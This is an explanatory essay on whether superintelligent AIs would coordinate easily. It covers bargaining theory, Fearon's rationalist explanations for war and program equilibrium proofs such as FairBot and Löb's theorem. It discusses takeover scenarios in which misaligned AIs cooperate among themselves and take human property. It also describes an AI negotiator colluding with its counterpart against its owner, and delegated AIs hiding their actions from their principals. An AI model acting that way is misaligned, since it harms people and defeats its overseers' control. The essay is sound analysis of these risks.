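# Would Superintelligent Agents Find Coordination Easy? The Arguments, the Evidence and What They Mean for AI Risk

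## Two expectations about a world with many advanced AIs

Coordination means reaching and keeping an arrangement that all parties prefer to what each would get by acting alone. Humans often fail at it. For example, two states may enter an arms race even though both would be safer and richer without one. People have created contracts, courts, property law and treaties to fail less often. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether very capable AIs would need such institutions. If AIs could easily agree on anything, they would not themselves need the institutions that some writers hope will protect humans. If agreement among AIs remains difficult, they may depend on law and property much as humans do, and an AI that seized what humans own might damage a system it needs.

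The AIs in question are superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its builders did not intend and would not endorse. The standard example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. It has nothing against humans, but it can use the resources they live on to make paperclips. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect superintelligences built with anything like present methods to have the wrong goals, and they expect human extinction to follow. The dispute over coordination mostly assumes misalignment, since AIs that cared about humans would already have enough reason to let them keep their property.

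The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency, which may be a single agent or a group acting as one, can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a moral code that all agents follow and enforce on one another. A multipolar world has several powerful agents, none of which can defeat all the rest. Bostrom observes that all singletons can solve global coordination problems. Conversely, twenty AIs that had solved every coordination problem among themselves would amount to a singleton, whatever separate goals they started from, so the line between the two kinds of world is blurry.

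### The two positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares hold that misaligned superintelligences would leave humans with nothing, whether one AI dominates or several agree among themselves. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say it is hard to predict whether one AI will outpace all its competitors. If several survive, they might build a joint successor that pursues a combination of their goals, find a way to fuse their minds, or stay separate and respect one another's property while ignoring any human claim. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky (2022) wrote that in a world of 20 superintelligences plus humanity, the natural equilibrium is that the 20 cooperate with each other and not with humanity. Humans cannot take part, he argues, because they cannot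 reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

The market-based view is that many AIs would go on relying on law, property and trade, and that these institutions could protect humans too. The economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Mark Miller hold versions of it, as does Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* proposes that AIs with stable goals should be able to earn wages and own things, because they would then have something to lose if property became insecure. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, makes a related proposal to give AIs the basic private-law rights that corporations already have, such as the right to make contracts and hold property. On Assadi's reading, their scheme works because AIs will want to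 buy human labor. His own does not require this, since even if humans were idle owners of land and shares, AIs would hesitate to rob them for fear of making everyone's property less secure. None of these writers promises safety, and Salib and Goldstein say outright that such rights are no panacea.

### From the speed of progress to the rights of AIs

The disagreement was at first about speed. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts, later collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, summarizes the two positions. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with no single moment at which it happened. Yudkowsky expected a jump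 to superintelligence within a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that keeps a set of self-improving tools to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He looked for a real example that might persuade an investor this could work, and the closest he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in 1968. Engelbart understood better than almost anyone that computers could help people build better computers, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without displacing anybody. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. Yudkowsky replied that human brains had taken over the world, and he attributed the difference between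 their success and Engelbart's failure to how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement.

Speed matters for coordination because it affects how many powerful AIs there will be. After a fast enough jump, there may be only one, with no equal to bargain with. Agreements came up only as a side issue in 2008. When Hanson listed the factors that determine how large a winner's lead over its rivals becomes, Yudkowsky suggested adding "compacts". He argued that competitors that can make and keep binding agreements to share the proceeds of a risky venture will end up less unequal.

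The argument about speed went on for years. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over the gradualist side in 2018, predicting that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. But *AGI Ruin* made Yudkowsky's conclusion less dependent on speed. Two of its points address people who expect many AIs and hope to play them off against each other. Yudkowsky replies that sufficiently intelligent AIs would stop competing and make a deal.

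From then on the dispute was about agreements as much as about speed. Yudkowsky and Miller debated for four hours in Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller* (2025), where Miller treated a singleton as the greatest danger. In February 2026 Assadi defended his proposal against Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, in the episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Salib and Goldstein's article, with which Assadi had already compared his proposal, appeared in the *Virginia Law Review* in June. In July Harsimony's *Personhood for digital minds is good* (2026) argued for giving digital minds market rights and legal liability while leaving voting rights for later. The opposition has grown too. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) announced a paper with Anthony Aguirre arguing that current AIs do not meet the legal definition of a person.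 That argument does not count against Assadi's proposal, which would reserve property rights for AIs whose desires persist from one situation to the next and would not give them to current systems.

### Two games

Both camps use terms from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two AIs, A and B, have promised not to build weapons against each other. Each can cooperate, by keeping the promise, or defect, by building weapons in secret. The table gives illustrative payoffs, A's first and B's second, in units of whatever each AI values.

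| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in either case, so defection is A's dominant strategy, and the same reasoning holds for B. In this game, called the prisoner's dilemma, both therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept their promise.

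A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because an AI that switched to cooperation alone would fall from 1 to 0, and it is the only equilibrium in the table. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from 1, 1 to 5, 0 is not a Pareto improvement, even though the total rises from 2 to 5, because B loses. Both players in the prisoner's dilemma would gain by moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3, but neither can bring about that Pareto improvement alone.

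Intelligence alone does not solve the problem, because a cleverer A would only find its dominant strategy sooner. The players need some way to change the payoffs or to make one player's choice depend on the other's. Law changes the payoffs. Suppose a court fines every defector 3 units. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2, less than the 3 for cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields −2, less than the 0 for cooperating, so cooperation becomes the dominant strategy. If the court catches only some defectors, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed 2, the most a player can gain by defecting. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to get the same result without a court, by examining each other's programs or by building a successor that both trust.

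Salib and Goldstein apply the same game to humans and AIs. They argue that under today's law, each side's dominant strategy is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, although the conflict would badly harm both. The rights they propose are meant to change those payoffs so that each side gains more from trading with the other than from fighting.

In a pure coordination game, nobody is tempted to cheat. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they crash. Both patterns are Nash equilibria, and the drivers only need to expect the same one. A focal point is an arrangement that people settle on because each expects the others to, and Assadi counts secure property as one. Actual property mixes the two games, because a thief who is never caught gains from stealing. Still, much of its stability comes from shared expectations, since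 people respect a title deed partly because they expect everyone else to.

Coordination games can also have one equilibrium that the players prefer to another, and in such games a failure of coordination among AIs could be good for humans. Suppose two AIs each get 10 while both respect everyone's property. If both switch at the same time to a rule that protects only AIs, they divide what humans owned and get 12 each. If only one switches, the disorder leaves each with 4. Both rules are Nash equilibria. The joint switch is a Pareto improvement if only the AIs are counted, and humans keep their property only as long as the AIs fail to coordinate it. Assadi has reasons to doubt the payoff of 12, chiefly that AIs might fear for their own holdings after watching one group lose everything.

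### Three questions that often run together

Assadi argues that if AIs had no coordination problems, they would lose their reason for keeping property rights, since such rights exist to solve those problems. He says much the same of a lone AI, which would have no other agents to alarm by stealing. His opponents could accept this reasoning, but Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences probably won't have coordination problems, while Assadi thinks they will.

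The two sides largely agree that AIs will coordinate better than humans do. Assadi expects this, and Filan said in the AXRP interview that it would be a crazy coincidence if humans already had every useful technique for coordinating. He suggested high-quality simulation of other agents as one they lack. Assadi agreed this would be useful, saying he would like to simulate a potential business partner in a thousand scenarios to check for fraud. So evidence that AIs reach agreements faster or with fewer resources than people do does little to decide between the two views.

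The claim that AIs will coordinate almost perfectly is much stronger, and Assadi's conditional depends on it. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin*, "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent." Assadi answers that fully rational parties can still fail to agree, because each knows things the other cannot check and neither can bind its future self. How close to perfect the AIs' coordination must be depends on the stakes. In the example with payoffs of 10 and 12, they need only one agreement, and they will make it if arranging it reduces each one's payoff by less than 2. Assadi likewise says that his argument works only if the AIs would lose more than they would gain by switching to another arrangement.

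Whether AIs will coordinate with one another but not with humans is a separate question. If AIs have coordination problems, they have a reason to keep some system of property, but that system need not include humans. Humans have many coordination problems and elaborate property law, yet the law doesn't give hens ownership of their eggs. Assadi's counterexample is a man selling ice cream on a beach, who coordinates far less skillfully than Amazon but is safe from expropriation by it. Near-perfect coordination would not settle the question either, since an AI that valued human welfare could insist on a share for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares's case does not depend on near-perfect coordination, because they expect humans to lose their property even in a civilization of separate AIs that enforce a rule of law among themselves.

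## Why rational agents fail to coordinate

Some failures of coordination come from limited intelligence. Negotiators overlook a deal that would have suited everyone, and governments go to war after overrating their own armies. More intelligent agents would make fewer such mistakes. Other failures would remain even if every party reasoned perfectly, because they result from what the parties know, what they can credibly promise and what they stand to gain. Economists and political scientists have studied these failures for decades, usually by asking why the parties do not just bargain.

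### Bargaining at no cost

The usual starting point is the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase. According to Medema's *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (2020), its core is that if agents are rational and transacting costs nothing, resources will go to their efficient use however the law first assigns the rights to them. Coase's 1960 example was a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbor's crops. Suppose some extra cattle earn the rancher 50 and destroy crops worth 80. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he gives up the extra cattle. If it does not, the farmer can offer him 65 to give them up, and both are 15 better off. The rancher gives up the extra cattle in either case, and the law affects only who pays whom.

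The world Yudkowsky pictures, in which superintelligences settle everything among themselves, resembles one where the Coase theorem holds. Coase did not think we live in such a world. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (Coase, 1991), he called the theorem a stepping stone to the study of economies with transaction costs. These costs arise because people have to discover prices, negotiate, draw up contracts, inspect what they receive and settle disputes. Superintelligences could do much of this with very little time or effort, since they could read every offer on a market and draft a contract in seconds.

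The Coase theorem requires more than free contracting. Economists disagree about what "zero transaction costs" includes, and Medema concludes that the theorem requires perfect information, so that each party knows the preferences and characteristics of all the others. It also presupposes legal rights. The farmer and the rancher in Coase's example bargain because neither expects the other to use violence.

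### Why war is a puzzle

No court protects states from one another in that way, and they sometimes go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why rational states would do so. He sets aside wars caused by irrational leaders, or by leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others bear its costs. The remaining wars are puzzling because war destroys things that both sides value, so both should prefer to agree in advance on a division that reflects the likely result and keep what the fighting would have destroyed.

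Suppose A and B could fight a war in which the winner takes the whole prize. A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, as fractions of the prize. A then expects *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from fighting and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, so both prefer peace if A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and its width is the total cost of the war. In his example, two parties dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning, and fighting costs each $20. Each expects $30 from war, so every split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 is better for both.

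The result needs three assumptions. There must be a true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it. The parties must be able to divide the prize finely. Neither party can be a gambler, meaning that each must like a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon finds this last assumption plausible for state leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception. It is less safe for AIs, because an AI whose goal required nearly the whole prize could reasonably prefer the gamble, and more intelligence would not change that preference.

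Fearon distinguishes limited intelligence from causes of war that would remain without it. Two general staffs with the same information may forecast a war differently because wars are complicated. He counts this as bounded rationality, since fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. Superintelligences might rarely fight for this reason. But the two explanations that Fearon finds convincing are that states can disagree because each has information the other lacks, and that even states that agree about everything can be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain.

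### Private information

Private information is something one party knows and the others cannot check. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. A would win a war with probability 0.9 if B is weak and 0.6 if B is strong. Only B knows which it is. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

A weak B expects 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from war, so it will give up everything. (A could leave it 1 to break the tie, which would barely change the result.) A strong B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30, so it accepts any demand up to 70 and fights over anything higher. If A demands everything and a strong B fights, A expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. A only needs to consider demanding 70 or 100, because a strong B would also fight over any demand in between, and a weak B would give up less than if A demanded 100.

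| | B is weak | B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 70** | B accepts; A gets 70 | B accepts; A gets 70 |
| **A demands 100** | B accepts; A gets 100 | B fights; A expects 50 |

Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B being strong. Demanding everything gives A an average of 100(1 − *q*) + 50*q* = 100 − 50*q*, which is more than 70 whenever *q* is below 0.6. If *q* is 0.3, demanding everything is worth 85, so A rationally accepts a 30% risk of war. When war comes, A expects 50 from it and B expects 30, although a split of 60 and 40 would have left each 10 better off.

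B could announce that it is strong, but A would learn nothing from this, because a weak B would say the same in the hope of getting 30 instead of nothing. A display of strength would convince A only if a weak B would lose more by making it than the 30 it could gain by bluffing. Fearon notes that states often send such signals by mobilizing troops or taking other steps that themselves risk war. In this example, a strong B has no reason to accept a loss to send one, because it expects 30 whether it fights or settles.

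Bargaining can also fail because revealing a strength can destroy it. Fearon recounts that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated even odds if Japan attacked at once. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia refused them because it did not believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan could not change Russia's mind by praising its own army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made it less likely to win. Assadi expects bargaining failures among AIs for the same reason.

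Peaceful trade has the same difficulty. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) consider one seller, one buyer and a single object. Each party knows what the object is worth to itself and regards the other's value as an independent random draw from a known range. The two ranges overlap, and any value within them is possible. They prove that no way of bargaining can then make the object change hands exactly when the buyer values it more, unless an outsider puts in money or someone takes part expecting to lose. The theorem covers many rounds of haggling as well as a single offer, because for any equilibrium of any bargaining game there is an equivalent procedure in which both parties report their true values to a mediator, and the proof shows that no such procedure works.

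The size of the loss depends on the case. Suppose each party's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one simple procedure, both parties name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. Because both shade their prices to get better terms, they trade only when *b* exceeds *s* by at least 1/4. For example, a seller who values the object at 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although both would have gained from trading at 0.5.

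No other procedure has higher expected gains in this case. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, give its expected gains as 9/64, compared with 1/6 if every worthwhile trade took place, so it captures about 84% of the possible gains. It misses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but those are the ones with the least to gain. A fixed price of 1/2, which each party can only accept or reject, captures 75% of the possible gains.

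These figures support only part of the market-based view. They show that perfectly rational agents can miss gains from trade, as Assadi holds. But in the uniform case the best procedure never misses a trade whose combined gain to the two parties is more than a quarter, so private information of this kind gives little reason to expect AIs to miss a deal that would greatly benefit all of them. The theorem does not apply when everyone knows that the buyer values the object more, because both will then always accept a price between their two ranges. The losses also vanish as markets grow, according to Kang and Vondrák, so a few superintelligences bargaining once over something large would be more exposed to the problem than thousands of AIs trading ordinary goods.

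Private information also invalidates the Coase theorem's claim that people will use resources the same way no matter who holds the rights at the start. Medema reports a proof by Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page that the best attainable outcome is biased toward the initial holder. There is more pollution than is efficient when polluters hold the rights, and less when their victims do. If AIs had to buy what they wanted from human owners, this bias would favor the humans.

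These results already assume perfect reasoning, so greater intelligence does not help agents bargain better under the same uncertainty, but it could reduce that uncertainty. In the war example, suppose A has a test that identifies B's type correctly 90% of the time. If A began with a 30% belief that B is strong, it now demands everything only when the test indicates weakness, and the chance of war falls from 30% to 3%. But if A began with a 70% belief, it would have made the safe demand without the test and avoided war. With the test, A demands everything whenever the result is "weak", and the chance of war rises from zero to 7%. A still gains on average, so it would use the test. Better information prevents war reliably only when it is nearly complete, and B may also be getting better at hiding its strength. Verified disclosure, which would let B prove its strength without asking A to trust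 it, would help more.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

A commitment problem arises when someone cannot bind their future self to keep a promise. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate because they can punish a cheat next time, but a gunslinger who is shot dead cannot retaliate.

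States face the gunslingers' problem when attacking first brings a large enough advantage. Suppose the prize is again 100, war costs each side 10, and whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.65. Each side then expects 0.65 × 100 − 10 = 55 from a surprise attack and will keep the peace only for a share of at least 55. Two such shares add up to 110, so no division of the prize can satisfy both sides. Yet both would do better with an even split than with a war in which they attack simultaneously. In general, no division can keep the peace when the first attacker's advantage, here 0.65 − 0.35, exceeds the combined costs of war as a fraction of the prize, here 0.2. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. He thinks it more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other obstacles to agreement more likely to lead to war.

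Changes in relative power can have the same effect even when nobody gains from surprise. Suppose A and B dispute a prize of 100 this year and another 100 next year, and that a war this year would settle both. A would win a war this year with probability 0.3, but A is growing, and next year it would win with probability 0.9. Each side still loses 10 by fighting. If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If B waits, the most A can give it this year is the whole of this year's prize, and next year A will take everything because B would expect nothing from fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100 to B, so B attacks. Both would do better under a deal that gave B all of this year's prize and 40 of next year's, since B would get 140 instead of an expected 130 and A would get 60 instead of an expected 50. But both know that A will have no reason to hand over the 40 next year.

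B attacks even though neither side is misinformed or malicious. In Fearon's general account, it does so because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his reasoning to AI and argues that commitment problems contribute more than private information to the risk of a pre-emptive war. AIs that improved at different speeds could face the same problem with each other, since a rival's power might triple within months. Intelligence would make the problem worse in one respect, because a superintelligent B would foresee next year's loss, while a short-sighted B might take this year's 100 without expecting it.

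Indivisible stakes seem to be a third cause of war. Fearon accepts that if only one prince can sit on a throne, perhaps no compromise exists. But he doubts that this often explains much, because states can usually add money or concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without a war. However, a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result. Suppose two equally strong parties can draw lots for an indivisible prize worth 100, and each expects 50 from the lottery and 40 from war. Both agree to draw, but the loser then has nothing and still expects 40 from fighting. The indivisible prize has become a commitment problem, so a superintelligence would need a way to hold the parties to the result more than a cleverer way to divide the prize.

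Greater intelligence helps with commitment if it gives agents new ways to bind themselves. Humans mostly rely on courts, deposits and reputation. AIs might also inspect each other's code, which would let them check a promise against the program that will carry it out. Without some way to bind themselves, two agents who understand each other perfectly will know that neither can be trusted to keep a promise.

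### Too many possible agreements

A self-enforcing arrangement can still be hard to reach, because others would work equally well. When neither party cares which arrangement they choose, as with the two drivers on a narrow road, communication almost completely solves this problem. Fearon thinks it farfetched that two states would stay in a bad equilibrium that both wanted to leave if their only problem were finding the better one. AIs that communicate quickly and expect one another to reason well should find this kind of coordination easier than humans do.

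Choosing an equilibrium is harder when the parties prefer different ones. Suppose two AIs must agree on a technical standard. One standard gives the first AI 10 and the second 6, the other reverses those payoffs, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Both AIs understand the game, but each has a reason to insist on the standard it prefers, and nothing in the game makes either standard the uniquely rational choice.

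The same problem arises whenever parties divide a gain. Suppose two agents each name a share of 100, and both get what they named if the shares total no more than 100, and nothing otherwise. A split of 50 and 50 is an equilibrium, but so are 80 and 20, or 99 and 1. Coase assumed that people would settle on something reasonable. The legal scholar Robert Cooter countered with what he called the Hobbes theorem, which says they will never agree on how to share the surplus. According to Medema, Cooter thought the case for this theorem was perhaps as strong as the case for Coase's. Real negotiators fall somewhere between the two, and custom usually helps them agree. Intelligent AIs could adopt a formula for dividing gains, but different formulas favor different parties, so they would have to agree on the formula first.

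With three or more parties, there may be no stable way to divide the gains. Medema gives a case in which two factories pollute a third firm, with profits in thousands of dollars. All three together can earn 40. The two factories could earn 15 by themselves, the first factory and the victim 31, and the second factory and the victim 36. A division is stable only if each pair receives at least what it could earn by itself. Those three amounts add up to 82 and count every firm twice, so the total would have to be at least 41, which is more than the 40 available. Whatever division the firms propose, some pair can do better by leaving, and if negotiation costs nothing, they can go on breaking and remaking deals forever.

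More intelligent firms could not find the missing 1 either, because it does not exist. Coase answered that the firms would sign contracts with penalty clauses, which solves the problem for parties that can enforce contracts. Cases like this may be uncommon. One calculation that Medema cites finds that bargaining succeeds five times in six if all payoffs are equally likely. But the case matters for Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences, because a group of 20 has far more possible breakaway coalitions than a group of three.

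Larger groups also attract free riders, who benefit from an agreement without contributing to it. Suppose a factory would stop polluting if paid 100, and ten neighbors would each gain 20 from clean air. They could pay 10 each and all be better off. But if one refuses, the other nine can still pay about 11 each and come out ahead. Each neighbor therefore has a reason to refuse, and a more intelligent neighbor would be better at hiding how much they value clean air. If several refuse, the deal fails. The usual remedy is to exclude non-payers from the benefit, which is possible for a road but hard for air.

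### Negotiators with their own interests

The obstacles so far arise even when each side acts as a single decision-maker. Often, though, one party (the agent) negotiates on behalf of another (the principal), and their interests can differ. A ruler who gains prestige from a war without fighting in it may reject a peace that would suit the country. Fearon leaves such cases out of his analysis but believes they are very important in practice.

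AIs might suffer less from principal-agent problems. A human firm hires people who want their own salaries and promotions, while an AI could run copies of itself. This would avoid the conflict of interest if the copies all wanted the same outcome, such as more paperclips in the world. Copies that each wanted their own memories to survive would compete as employees do. An AI that delegated work to different AIs would have to check that they shared its goal. Greater intelligence would help a principal monitor its agents, but it would also help the agents hide what they were doing.

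The problem also affects humans who hope AIs will bargain for them. A misaligned AI negotiating for its owner could agree with its counterpart on terms that suit both AIs and leave the owner with little. This would be a failure between the owner and their own AI, since the two AIs would have coordinated well.

### Cleverness and incentives

People who expect AIs to coordinate well often argue that sufficiently intelligent AIs would see that coordination gets them more of what they want, and would find a way around any obstacle. They suggest that AIs might learn to interpret each other's internals or use a different theory of rational choice, but they don't think the argument depends on anyone being able to describe the method in detail yet.

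The opposing argument is that agents defect because defecting benefits them, as in the prisoner's dilemma, not because they are stupid. Intelligence might even do harm if clever agents are more easily persuaded by a cold argument for striking first. John von Neumann, a brilliant mathematician and one of the founders of game theory, favored a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The United States did not follow his advice, and the two countries never fought a nuclear war. The episode could also be evidence that von Neumann misjudged the game, in which case a better reasoner might have been less dangerous.

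The argument from incentives is correct for any game whose rules stay fixed. Fearon's commitment problems and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem are both instances of it, and no amount of intelligence lets a player escape them. But humans have often changed the rules. Coase points out that money freed traders from having to find someone who both had what they wanted and wanted what they had. Stock exchanges set detailed rules for what their members may trade, when they may trade it, and how they must settle, and Coase describes these rules as in effect a private law. These inventions took intelligence, and they worked without making traders any less self-interested.

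The argument from capability is therefore most plausible as a prediction that AIs will invent better coordination devices than money and courts. It does not follow that these devices will need almost no resources or overcome every obstacle, so the case for each one has to be made separately. The AIs would also first have to agree on who supplies the resources and whose terms they adopt.

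## Agreements between agents that can read each other's programs

One computer program can read another's code before choosing a move, so two AIs in the prisoner's dilemma might be able to check each other's promises without a court. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, and the field is now called open-source game theory. Yudkowsky coauthored one of the main papers.

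### A program that cooperates only with its copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the text of the other and then either cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, so neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

Tennenholtz gives the example of a one-line program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Later writers call it CliqueBot. Under the payoffs used earlier, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If players A and B both submit CliqueBot, they get 3 each. If A submits anything else while B submits CliqueBot, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable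 even though the players meet only once and no court can fine them. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because nobody can get more than 1 against a program that always defects.

CliqueBot is fragile because it compares programs' text and ignores their behavior. Caspar Oesterheld, who researches these games at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) that one extra space would break the agreement. Rewording the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" would also break it, even though the meaning is the same. Copies of one AI model would match automatically, but AIs from rival companies would have to agree on the exact text beforehand. Programs that compare more loosely are easier to cheat. In an early tournament, many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words, and as Oesterheld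 remembers it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A better program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies one such program, called FairBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Any program can be encoded as a number, so arithmetic can express statements about what programs do. If the axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

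When two FairBots meet, a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate. This outcome is harder to see because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection therefore both look consistent.

The theorem concerns sentences of the form "if X is provable, then X is true". One might expect a reliable system of axioms to prove this sentence for every X. Löb showed in 1955 that it can do so only when it can also prove X itself. In other words, if the axioms prove "if X is provable, then X is true", they also prove X. For two FairBots, let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates. The argument then has five steps:

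1. If A is provable, FairBot 2 will find the proof and cooperate, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true. Both facts follow from the programs' code, so the axioms can prove them.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
3. Therefore, if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true. The axioms can prove this sentence as well.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".
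5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows how a single finite proof that refers to itself can replace an endless series of proofs about proofs. Logicians can construct a sentence S that amounts to "if S is provable, then both FairBots cooperate". Suppose S is provable. The axioms then prove what S states, and they also prove that S is provable, because arithmetic can express the mechanical checking of a proof. Together these give a proof that both FairBots cooperate, so by step 3 they do. This shows that if S is provable, both FairBots cooperate, which is what S states. The argument has therefore proved S, so S is provable and both FairBots cooperate.

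Unlike CliqueBots, two FairBots cooperate even if their designers used different programming languages. Under fairly mild conditions, they also cooperate if they use different axioms.

FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. When the opponent is FairBot, the second proof must show that FairBot will find no proof of the false statement that the constant defector cooperates. This requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove if it is consistent. PrudentBot therefore adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic as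 an axiom for this check.

The table gives what each program earns against various opponents, using the payoffs above.

| | Exact copy of itself | FairBot | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column. It does better than FairBot only by exploiting a party that cooperates unconditionally, so agents of this kind would treat each other well but have no reason to be kind to someone who cannot retaliate.

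### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described may search forever, which no real computer can do. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch studied a version that considers only proofs up to some length *k* and defects if it finds none. Two such programs defect against each other if *k* is too small for either to complete a proof. Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which implies that they cooperate once *k* is large enough.

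According to *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), it is still an open problem how large *k* must be. A program that searched for a proof by trying every possible string in alphabetical order would need time exponential in the proof's length. But the theorem holds for any search order. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) observes that two programs that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. Designers could supply that proof along with the program.

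Critch and colleagues also show that intuition can be badly wrong about these games. They call the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". When they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, around 95% wrongly guessed that the proof search would run out and both programs would defect. The opposite design, CUPOD, cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. For large *k*, two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier and never exploits anyone. This again follows from Löb's theorem, because a proof that both will defect would make both defect. Making two agents transparent to each other can therefore destroy cooperation that depended on each giving the other the benefit of the doubt.

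Another program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two such programs cooperate with each other, although they might seem bound to wait for each other forever. Each also cooperates with DUPOC.

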